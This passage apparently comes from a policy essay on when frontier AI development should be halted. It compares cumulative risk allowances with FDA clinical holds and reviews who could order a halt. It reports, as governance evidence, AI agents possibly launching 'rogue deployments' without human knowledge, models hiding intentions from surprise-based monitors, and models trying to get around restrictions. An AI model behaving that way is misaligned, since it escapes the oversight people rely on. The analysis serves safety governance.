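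### Who has to prove that the allowance is spent

The case for putting the burden of proof on developers is much the same as for exemptions. But a developer that asks for an exemption has already used up its permission to take risks, whereas here the question is whether that permission has ended. Nobody today could prove to a determined sceptic that the hazard is below 10 percent a month, so if the burden on developers were strict, the allowance could effectively end as soon as one assessor raised a serious worry.

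METR's reviews of Anthropic show why it matters who carries the burden of proof. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. According to thezvi's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method of a risk report later that year but agreed that the risk was low. If developers carry the burden, a weak argument is enough to cause a halt even when the reviewer thinks the conclusion is right, whereas if the regulator carries it, there is no halt, because the best-informed outsider agrees that the risk is low.

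Shifting the burden of proof as evidence builds up would avoid both extremes. The regulator would carry it at first. Once any assessor with a well-argued case found that the allowance was exhausted, the developer would have a fixed time to respond to that estimate. Once the combined total reached the limit, the halt would begin, and it would stay in force during any attempt by the developer to show an error.

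### How far anyone can estimate the risk now

Koessler et al. (2024) argued that risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them, because past incidents provided little data and researchers poorly understood why AI systems fail. They suggested, among other things, that crossing a risk limit should trigger extra tests or a notice to the regulator, who could then veto the project. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) asked whether company safety levels reflect the actual risk and whether different evaluators would assign the same level. Kasirzadeh also warned that several models could each stay below a threshold but exceed it together. A shared allowance is meant to count this combined risk.

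Two years later, the main published assessments still describe risk in words. METR's Frontier Risk Report concludes that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The report gives no probability, and the AI Futures Project notes that its own scheme would need one.

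Anthropic described the risk from misaligned actions by its summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The investor site Webull adds that Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because it was less certain. That caution is sensible, but "low" can't be added to a running total unless it is given a number. If it means 0.1 percent a month, a 10 percent allowance lasts nearly nine years. If it means 1 percent a month, the allowance lasts less than a year.

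One Anthropic researcher puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). An estimate like this can be counted against an allowance only if the period it covers is known. Spread evenly, 10 percent is about 0.9 percent a month over one year, but about 0.09 percent a month over ten years. The surveys Gan cites put the median estimate among AI researchers at 5 to 10 percent. People who work on catastrophic risk tend to give much higher figures, partly because those who expect a catastrophe are more likely to take such jobs.

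Numerical models exist for some kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack, but they estimate financial damage and do not cover loss of control. *CENTRY* is more general. It defines risk as expected harm, the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. A program predicts how a deployed AI system will interact with its surroundings and measures how far the actual behaviour differs from the prediction. From these differences it infers how much the system's data, hardware and models each contribute to the risk, then adjusts the system's use of them. The updated estimates include a measure of their uncertainty.

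The method has serious limits as a trigger for a halt. It does not measure the overall risk, the size of the harms or their probabilities, and its mathematical guarantees hold only under stated assumptions. The basic version covers a single system and omits human oversight and interactions between AI systems, though these can be added. Surprise is also an unreliable sign of danger, because a model that hid its intentions and behaved as usual would cause no surprise.

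### Capability results, incidents and compute

Regulators could instead rely on things they can measure, of which capability results are the most precise. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising nearly twice as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The ends of that range differ by less than a factor of two, while the three assessors' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

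Even so, people disagree about what the result means. Anthropic promises stronger safeguards by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR estimates an overall speed-up factor of about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, and attributes roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic is about at the threshold if all acceleration counts, but just short of it, at nearer 1.8, if only AI's contribution does. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by thezvi, thinks the models have already crossed it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it hard to say by how much, Mother Jones reports. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

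A capability score can't be used to measure hazard until someone has estimated how dangerous each level of capability is. Tests also stop being useful once models reach the top scores, and a blogger who read the August report notes that Anthropic's models had done so on the company's best task-based tests for automated research.

Incidents are closer to actual danger. In its review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is reasonable evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Even with a hazard of 25 percent a month, a year would have a 5 percent chance of passing without a catastrophe. Ruling out a hazard of 1 percent a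 month with the same confidence would take 25 years without one. In the three-assessor example, the arithmetic mean triggers a halt at 2.8 months. If no catastrophe had occurred by then, someone who began by trusting all three assessors equally would have lowered the weight on the most worried one only from 33 percent to 28 percent. Near misses happen more often and provide more evidence, but nobody knows how many to expect for each catastrophe.

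Computing power is the easiest measure to count but the least informative. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models that need closer study. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a limit on compute alone would have missed it.

A regulator could combine these measures with direct estimates by fixing a charge in advance. Assessors would agree, perhaps once a year, how much hazard to count for each month at each level of capability, and auditors would then measure only that level. Most of the argument would then happen on one occasion, before anyone knows which company will be affected. Companies may still press for a change when a charge becomes inconvenient. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any frontier lab whose model crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to modify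 the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Serious incidents should therefore be able to raise the charge at once, while a reduction should face the same delay as an increase in the limit.

### When the allowance ran out months ago

Better evidence may show that the allowance ran out some time ago. Suppose assessors have counted 1 percent a month for eight months, a total of 0.08, and then discover that the hazard was 2 percent all along. The true total is 0.16, and the allowance ran out nearly three months before the discovery. The regulator should have ordered a stop after two and a half months to leave room for the hazard that continues after a stop. Even if development ends on the day of the discovery, existing models will add another 0.035 on the earlier assumptions, bringing the probability of catastrophe over the whole period to about 18 percent.

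The corrected total is already high enough to require withdrawing deployed models, so the regulator should skip the milder bands, as it should after a sudden jump in capability. Developers' compliance with the rules in force at the time is a good reason not to punish them, but it does not reduce the total. Penalties make sense only for a company that concealed evidence. Anthropic itself disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers it uses against chemical and biological misuse, and revised its earlier risk rating as a result. If such disclosures brought fines, companies would look less hard for gaps.

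Delays of this kind may be normal. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November and assessed the risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July, nearly four months earlier. The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by that date. At a hazard of 1 percent a month, a record that is always that far behind understates the total by about 0.037, more than a third of the allowance. A stop planned for a true total of 0.078 would have to come when the record shows 0.041.

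## How medicine stops a trial: monitoring committees and clinical holds

Researchers who test a drug on patients also have to decide when uncertain evidence of harm is strong enough to stop the trial. In the United States, this decision involves data monitoring committees and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A data monitoring committee is a group of outside experts who follow a trial's results and advise its sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial. The FDA can suspend a trial by issuing an order called a clinical hold.

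### The monitoring committee

The idea of a formal monitoring committee dates from 1967, when advisers to the National Heart Institute recognised that people closely involved in a trial could not be fully objective about its early results. FDA's draft guidance for sponsors, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), describes how such a committee should work.

The sponsor usually appoints the committee's members, who include clinicians and at least one biostatistician. The sponsor pays them for this work, but they should have no other current financial ties to it or its direct competitors. According to FDA, people with strong views about the treatment are also usually unsuitable.

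The committee and the sponsor agree on a charter, ideally before the first patient enrols. It states how often the committee will meet, what data it will see and what it may recommend. They settle this early because anyone who has already seen the results could choose rules to fit those results.

In many trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. An independent statistician does know, and prepares a report comparing the two groups. The committee discusses it in a closed session with only the statistician present. The sponsor may attend an open session on matters such as enrolment and missing data, but it does not see the comparison, because knowing it might influence how the sponsor ran the trial or analysed the results.

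The committee then makes a recommendation, usually that the trial continue as designed. It can also recommend a lower dose, a warning to patients, a pause in enrolment or an end to the trial. The sponsor decides whether to follow the advice. FDA requires a committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot give consent.

### Spending an allowance of error

A committee that checks the data repeatedly is more likely to be misled by chance. If a drug has no effect, a single test at the usual 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of wrongly showing an effect. With four such tests, evenly spaced through the trial, the chance that at least one does so is about 13 percent.

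In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed boundaries that demand very strong evidence early in a trial and nearly the ordinary amount at the end. Their method assumes a fixed number of evenly spaced looks. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets made the timing flexible with a spending function, which gives the total error a committee may have used by the time a fraction t of the data is in. Statisticians write the permitted error as α, so they call this alpha spending. For a total of 5 percent, the version that imitates O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries is

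α(t) = 4 · [1 − Φ(2.24 / √t)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table applies it to four looks. A standard error is the typical size of a difference due to chance.

| Share of the data collected | Error spent so far | Difference between the groups needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 0.0015 percent | 4.33 standard errors |
| 50 percent | 0.31 percent | 2.96 standard errors |
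| 75 percent | 1.9 percent | 2.36 standard errors |
| 100 percent | 5 percent | 2.01 standard errors |

A single test at the end would need 1.96 standard errors, so the three early looks raise the final threshold only slightly. If the committee adds a look when 60 percent of the data are in, the function allows a cumulative false-positive risk of 0.76 percent by then, and the statistician recalculates the later boundaries.

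This resembles a cumulative risk allowance, but it limits the chance of a wrong conclusion rather than the chance of harm. The statistician can also calculate exactly how much of the allowed error each look uses, while assessors of AI risk have to estimate the hazard.

The function saves most of the allowance for late in the trial, which seems attractive for AI because the late months are the most dangerous, but it would be extremely strict early on. Under the 10 percent allowance described earlier, which equals a cumulative hazard of 0.105, developers could use only 0.0064 in the first half of the period. In Gan's takeoff scenario, even the low starting hazard of 0.0047 a month would use that up in about six weeks.

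Committees usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it because the drug works. FDA considers this generally appropriate, but accepts that if a drug seems to be working, the committee may want to measure a possible side effect more precisely before it decides. The case for halting AI development on weak evidence similarly relies on demanding less proof of harm than of benefit.

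### A trial that its committee stopped

The Women's Health Initiative, an American study funded by the government, gave 16,608 postmenopausal women either oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The investigators planned to follow them for about eight and a half years. Because the hormones might cause breast cancer, the trial had a specific plan for monitoring that risk, according to the FDA.

Before recommending that the trial stop, the committee advised the investigators to tell the women about early increases in heart attacks, strokes and blood clots, which they did in 2000 and 2001. On 31 May 2002, after an average of 5.2 years of follow-up, the breast cancer results crossed the stopping boundary, and an index of the main harms and benefits also pointed to overall harm. The committee recommended ending the trial, and the sponsor ended it that July.

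The investigators reported in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that women on the hormones had about eight extra cases of invasive breast cancer per 10,000 women each year. No individual doctor would have noticed such a small increase, but the committee could detect it because it was comparing groups of thousands of women.

### The clinical hold

A sponsor has to obey a clinical hold, whereas a monitoring committee can only advise. Title 21, section 312.42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010), sets out the rules, and FDA's current *IND Application Procedures* matches it on the main points. A sponsor files an IND, or investigational new drug application, before testing a drug on people.

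FDA may hold a first-phase trial, the earliest kind in people, if:

- participants face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the investigators are not qualified;
- the brochure that tells investigators about the drug is misleading or incomplete;
- the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks; or
- a trial for a life-threatening disease excludes men or women with the disease because the drug might harm their fertility or future children.

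It may hold a later-phase trial for any of these reasons, or if the trial's design is clearly unable to meet its objectives.

Before imposing a clinical hold, FDA tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. An FDA division director, or someone acting for the director, can impose the hold by telephone. The order must identify the trials it covers and briefly explain the reason for the hold, and a written explanation must follow within 30 days. In a trial already under way, no new patients may start the drug, and existing patients should stop taking it unless FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

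A full hold stops every trial under an application, while a partial hold stops only some trials or parts of a trial. CancerNetwork's *FDA issues partial clinical hold on lorigerlimab trial in gynecologic cancers* describes a partial hold after serious safety events in four patients, including one treatment-related death. The developer had already paused enrolment and told the FDA. New patients could not join, but those already in the trial could continue treatment.

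A partial hold can still seriously set back a drug's development. In September 2026, FDA placed one on an epilepsy drug, and it affected a study that some analysts thought necessary for approval, according to *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven's epilepsy drug* (Alvarado, 2026).

To have a hold lifted, the sponsor corrects the problems and submits a complete response. FDA must reply in writing within 30 days and give its reasons. If it misses the deadline, the trial stays stopped. The default is the opposite for new applications, where a sponsor may start its trial after 30 days if FDA does not object. The sponsor can ask FDA to reconsider a hold, and if the hold lasts a year, FDA may move the application to inactive status.

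FDA's deadline for replying applies only when a sponsor's response is complete, so an official could gain time by calling a response incomplete. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reports that FDA narrowed this loophole in 2018 by setting a time limit for telling sponsors that something is missing.

### How often holds happen and how long they last

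FDA's drug centre imposed 380 clinical holds in fiscal year 2022, 259 full and 121 partial, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). That was the highest number in 12 years and almost twice the 198 imposed in 2012. FDA's centre for biological products imposed 115 in calendar year 2022.

These counts do not measure how likely a trial is to be put on hold. The best available comparison is from fiscal year 2013, when the drug centre received 1,410 new applications and put 8.9 percent of them on hold within the first 30 days, most often over how the sponsor made the drug. More than half of the applications put on hold became active within a year.

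Clinical holds on cell and gene therapies tend to concern patient safety. Among 33 holds that companies announced from 2020 to 2022, the most common trigger was an adverse event or a death. About 80 percent of the holds had ended by the close of the period studied, after an average of 6.2 months. The length of individual holds varies widely, and Pink Sheet lists one that lasted two months and another that lasted a year.

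Critics think the FDA uses holds too readily. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, complained to Pink Sheet that some trials never come off hold, even after several rounds of questions. Two members of Congress worried in 2023 that officials were holding cell and gene therapy trials over problems that talking to the sponsors could have resolved. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's biological products centre, gave other explanations for the holds, including inexperienced sponsors, missing information and his staff's workload.

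A sponsor can also go to court. Regenxbio sued FDA in November 2019, claiming that the agency had not given a reasoned explanation for holding its eye treatment without warning. FDA lifted the hold two months later, though the lawsuit may not have been the reason. When an agency has to explain a hold, the company has specific reasons it can challenge.

### When Sarepta refused to stop

The FDA does not have the same power over a product it has approved as it has over a trial. Sarepta Therapeutics sells Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. By June 2025, two teenage boys who could not walk independently had died after treatment, and the company had stopped shipments for such patients. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure* recounts that a third death became public in July, when a 51-year-old man was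 reported to have died in an early trial of another Sarepta gene therapy.

On 18 July, the FDA put Sarepta's trials for a different group of muscle diseases on hold. It also asked the company to voluntarily stop all shipments of Elevidys, and the company refused. In a letter to patients' families that day, Sarepta (2025) promised to keep supplying patients who could still walk. Sarepta's shares were down nearly 35 percent that afternoon (Satija, 2025, *US FDA to request Sarepta to stop all shipments of gene therapy*).

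Sarepta and FDA disagreed about how relevant the third death was to the safety of Elevidys. Muscular Dystrophy News' *Sarepta voluntarily halts Elevidys shipments in US after FDA request* reports that Sarepta pointed out that the two therapies differed in the disease they treated, their dose and how they were made. FDA was worried because both use the same virus to carry genes into the body, and immune reactions to such viruses can damage the liver. All three patients appeared to have died of acute liver failure.

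On 21 July Sarepta agreed to pause all US shipments of Elevidys from the end of the next day. It wanted to preserve a good working relationship with FDA, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta Concedes to FDA Request, Suspends US Shipments of Elevidys*. American and Brazilian authorities then concluded that the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil was unrelated to Elevidys. By 30 July, Sarepta had resumed shipments for patients who could walk, on FDA's recommendation, while the pause continued for other patients (AABB, *Sarepta Resumes Select Gene Therapy Shipments Following FDA Recommendation*, 2025).

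The full pause lasted about a week. FDA has other legal powers over approved products, including suspending a licence, but here Sarepta complied with a request. The company needed the agency's cooperation on a new safety label and would need its approval for future products. An AI developer that can release its next model without anyone's approval would have less reason to comply.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

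The dispute over the shared virus has a close parallel in AI. A company may build several products on the same underlying model, or train different models by the same method. If one of them behaves dangerously, the regulator has some reason to halt the others until it knows whether the shared model or method is the cause. The company should be able to show that the cause lies elsewhere.

Private access to data would also be useful, and evaluators embedded in AI companies could have something similar. But a committee could not keep results from an AI developer as it does from a drug trial's sponsor, because the developer runs its own models and usually sees the results first. The committee could still keep its test questions secret, and it could publish only the current warning band instead of the exact running total. A company that did not know how close the total was to the next boundary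 would find it harder to rush in a training run before the total crossed it, though the company would also have less time to prepare.

FDA's advice against members with strong views would be difficult to follow for AI, because most people who know enough to estimate the risk of an AI takeover have strong views about it. In the earlier example of three assessors, excluding such people might leave only the middle estimate, with no evidence that it was the right one. FDA also warns that too rigid a view of independence can exclude the most knowledgeable researchers. For AI, it seems better to require that members be financially independent of the companies and to accept that they will disagree about the danger.

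OpenAI's August announcement lacked a pass mark for restarting its largest training run. A charter would have set one by naming the tests, the boundaries and the dates of interim reviews before anyone saw the results. The charter would also need to bind the developer. If the company could reject the committee's advice, as a drug sponsor can, the committee would be a weak safeguard against a catastrophe that mostly harms people outside the company.

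Partial holds fit AI well. A regulator could stop new customers from getting a model while hospitals that depend on it keep their access, or stop one training run without stopping a company's other research. By default, FDA requires patients already taking a drug to stop unless there is a safety reason to continue, which is stricter than a capability freeze. An AI regulator could make withdrawal the default for a model that caused a serious incident and exempt users whom a sudden withdrawal would endanger.

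FDA's power to halt a trial when it lacks the information to assess the risk would be especially valuable for AI, because a regulator could halt a model without first proving that it was dangerous. At present, though, the same power might justify halting almost every frontier training run, because nobody can estimate the risk well. AI developers would therefore need a list of what an application must contain, as drug sponsors already have.

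Written reasons would protect companies from arbitrary orders and tell them what to fix. The order suspending Claude Fable 5, for example, gave no details. FDA would have had to give a brief explanation immediately, but its 30-day limit for the written explanation would have been too long for a suspension that ended after 18 days. Written reasons also help when officials leave, because a new official must know what the problem was to judge whether the company has fixed it. BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the acting heads of FDA's drug and biological products centres are each the sixth person in the job since January 2025.

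### Where trials are different

Trial committees learn from repeated harms. The Women's Health Initiative could compare breast cancer cases in two groups, but an AI takeover would happen at most once, and there would be no control group. The FDA also has long experience of whole trials going wrong. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that 977 of 28,561 stopped trials in a public registry ended over safety or side effects. That is only about 3.4 percent, but it is still many cases from which to learn which warnings were serious.

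Less serious misbehaviour by AI systems can be counted. Suppose a committee gives an old model and a new one the same 10,000 tasks. It counts 20 attempts by the old model to get around its restrictions and 45 by the new one. The difference is about 3.1 standard errors, enough to cross the halfway boundary in the earlier table. The committee could conclude that the new model misbehaves more often, but it could not use the result to estimate the hazard, just as it could not with other near misses.

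A trial also has a planned end, which the spending function depends on. The committee knows how many patients or events it expects, so it can tell when half the data is in. Nobody knows how many dangerous months of AI development remain. If a regulator spread an allowance over five years by this function and the takeoff came at the end of the second year, less than 2 percent of the allowance would be available by then. The regulator could measure progress by capability instead of time, but would then have to guess the level at which the danger ends.

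Patients in a trial normally consent to it and bear most of the risk, whereas people exposed to catastrophic AI risk have not consented. The FDA requires monitoring committees for emergency research done without consent, and its reasoning would support stricter oversight of AI than of an ordinary drug trial.

Competition is the hardest difference between medicine and AI to handle. A rival drug company can gain from a hold, but it usually needs years of its own trials, under the same regulator, before it can sell a competing drug. If an AI hold lasted 6.2 months, the average for gene therapy, the nearest Chinese company would have time to catch up, by Scher and colleagues' estimate. Less careful American companies could catch up sooner if the hold covered only the leader. An AI regulator would need to answer a developer's response to a hold much faster than FDA does, perhaps within days, or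 hold all the developers under its authority at once.

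## Who could order a halt in frontier AI

A halt authority is a person or body that a developer must obey when told to stop. To do the job well, it needs good information about the models, independence from the people who profit from them, the ability to act quickly and the power to enforce its decision. The table gives a rough judgement of how well four possible authorities met these needs at the start of December 2026. Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company with access to its systems.

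| Possible holder | Information | Independence | Speed | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and automatic systems | Very good, but about one activity | Low | Seconds to an hour | Over that activity |
| Executives and boards | Good, about one company | Low for executives, higher for boards | Hours to weeks | Over the whole company |
| Embedded evaluators | Good within an agreed scope | Moderate | Weeks to months | None |
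| Governments | Poor, unless companies must report | High towards companies, lower towards politicians | Hours to years | Over companies in their territory |

The people closest to a model can tell when it is misbehaving, but not when a shared allowance has run out, because that also depends on every other developer. Emergency stops and halts for an exhausted allowance may therefore need different authorities to order them.

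### Staff and automatic systems

OpenAI's own safety, security and research staff are responsible for emergency stops under its 30-minute rule of August 2026, and should pause an activity if they can't clear a serious alert in time. Help Net Security reports that the rule covers reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI extended it to all tool use by Astra after concluding on 7 August that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

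This rule's best feature is that doubt leads to a pause. Stopping one training run for an afternoon does little harm compared with a catastrophe, so the company can tolerate many false alarms. The Insider reports that OpenAI's newer Control Room system can stop a model in 35 seconds, so the human decision is probably the slowest part of a halt.

But the staff who make that decision depend on the company for their jobs. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make other employees more cautious about opposing their managers.

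The rule also has no connection to cumulative risk. A model that never sets off an alert still uses up the allowance every month.

### Executives and boards

The chief executive usually makes decisions that go above the research teams. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the chief executive or their appointee accepts or rejects. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI said in August that it would update the framework.

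Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", who had to inform the board. Under Google DeepMind's framework, an unnamed corporate governance body approves releases. This fits the Future of Life Institute's complaint that outsiders cannot tell who could overrule the executives.

Executives have excellent information and can stop all of the company's work within hours. But they have the most to lose from a halt, so they are a poor choice to decide whether an allowance has run out.

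The White House Accord of September 2026 adds some supervision. The companies agreed to four layers of control, whose wording The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- technical controls that monitor models during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing; and
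- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the teams and auditors and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The Accord doesn't mention halts, though a committee with a duty to get problems fixed could reasonably claim the right to stop work until they were fixed. The company chooses both the committee and the auditor. There is also no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so one company's clean audit may mean much less than another's.

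A board may have clear legal authority to order a halt and still be unable to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. Although that dispute was not about halting a model, a board that tried to stop the company's main product for six months could expect at least as much resistance.

### Embedded evaluators

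In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators with employee-like access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since come much closer than OpenAI to keeping its commitment.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence rules out owning shares in the company they assess. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. It adds that employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models.

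Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in a few predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. These terms apply only to evaluators at the top level of a three-level system. Those at the bottom level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November, on narrower terms. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. A worried engineer is therefore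 unlikely to reach the assessors without the company knowing.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. As thezvi notes, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

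OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the limits of its work. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats that right as essential, and the right at least lets readers see which questions nobody could check. Still, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) fairly points out that OpenAI often approves the members of the research teams and decides which staff they may meet.

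None of the published accounts describes an evaluator at either company who can stop a training run or a release. Evaluators can warn the company and, later, the public. The company partly controls how much later, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for an agency that can restrict the bank's activities, and METR has no such agency behind it. Embedded evaluators would make good informants for a halt authority if the law let them report to it directly and protected them from losing access for doing so.

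### What governments can already do

The European Commission has the clearest legal power over released models. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, it can require a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model or restrict its availability. The Commission can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and evaluate the model itself or through independent experts it appoints. A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model. If a provider disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

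These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have ordered a withdrawal yet. The process may be slow, because officials can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company and accept binding commitments in place of an order. The power to withdraw a model also applies only to the European market. The Commission could not use it to stop a training run in Texas or an American company's internal use of a model in California, so it cannot prevent most step hazard this way.

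The US government can act much faster, as it did when it used export controls against Claude Fable 5 in June. But those controls restrict who may access a technology, and Congress did not write them to manage the risk of AI takeover. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the newer federal measures as light regulation. Officials can examine frontier models before release under a voluntary system that Trump ordered in June. The Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October, will coordinate federal policy and has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities.

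State laws in California and New York mainly require transparency about safety procedures and incidents. California has also sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court could eventually order the company to change its practices, but most lawsuits last longer than a training run.

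### Proposals for a US agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground unsafe aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would check for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

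That proposal dealt with deployment. By November, Amodei also wanted authorities to be able to block training. This power matters more for a risk allowance because step hazard begins before release. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that under his plan a qualified agency could extend the 60-to-90-day waiting period. Companies would have to report large training runs before starting them, because an agency can't block a run it doesn't know about.

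His company's lobbying has not been entirely consistent with this. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate whose criticisms thezvi lists, objects that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic seemed to make it extremely hard for federal officials to block a model, while overriding much of state law. In his November essay, however, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and thezvi strongly agrees.

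Congress is unlikely to create a strong agency soon. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, counts at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats after the November elections. If every Democrat voted for a bill, it would still need the votes of four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin suggests avoiding a veto by putting proper funding for CAISSI, the federal body most likely to regulate AI, into a spending bill that the president would find hard to reject. He also sees signs that large majorities might support "kill switches", but these would achieve little without a law defining who may use them and when.

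### Objections to a government halt authority

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has long accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock out its competitors. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that a federal testing body would become a "DMV for AI", with models waiting for approval while China moves ahead. This is a serious objection to licensing every release, but it has less force against a halting rule, which requires no queue until the allowance is nearly gone and then stops the largest developers first. Such a rule would hardly affect a start-up that trains nothing near the frontier. It would, however, shut out any start-up that hoped to reach the frontier, and the leading companies might welcome that.

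Companies can also capture the assessors. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, although the two already run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A regulator could break the link between a company's money and its assessment results by collecting a levy from all frontier developers and using it to pay the assessors.

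**Political misuse.** An official who could halt one company at will could use that power to punish its chief executive or help a competitor. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. That is somewhat unfair, since Amodei called in his June proposal for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but he did not say there what the protection would be.

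A shared allowance offers some protection, because every developer must halt when it runs out and an official can't choose the target. The official could still try to influence the risk estimates, and would need some power to act against a single company after an incident. Requiring written reasons and allowing a fast appeal to a court would make that power harder to abuse. The halt should normally stay in force during the appeal, or a company could gain months of development by suing.

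**Lack of expertise.** Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Outside experts struggle too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that a team with an employee's access also gets as many documents as an employee does. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the team, found that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

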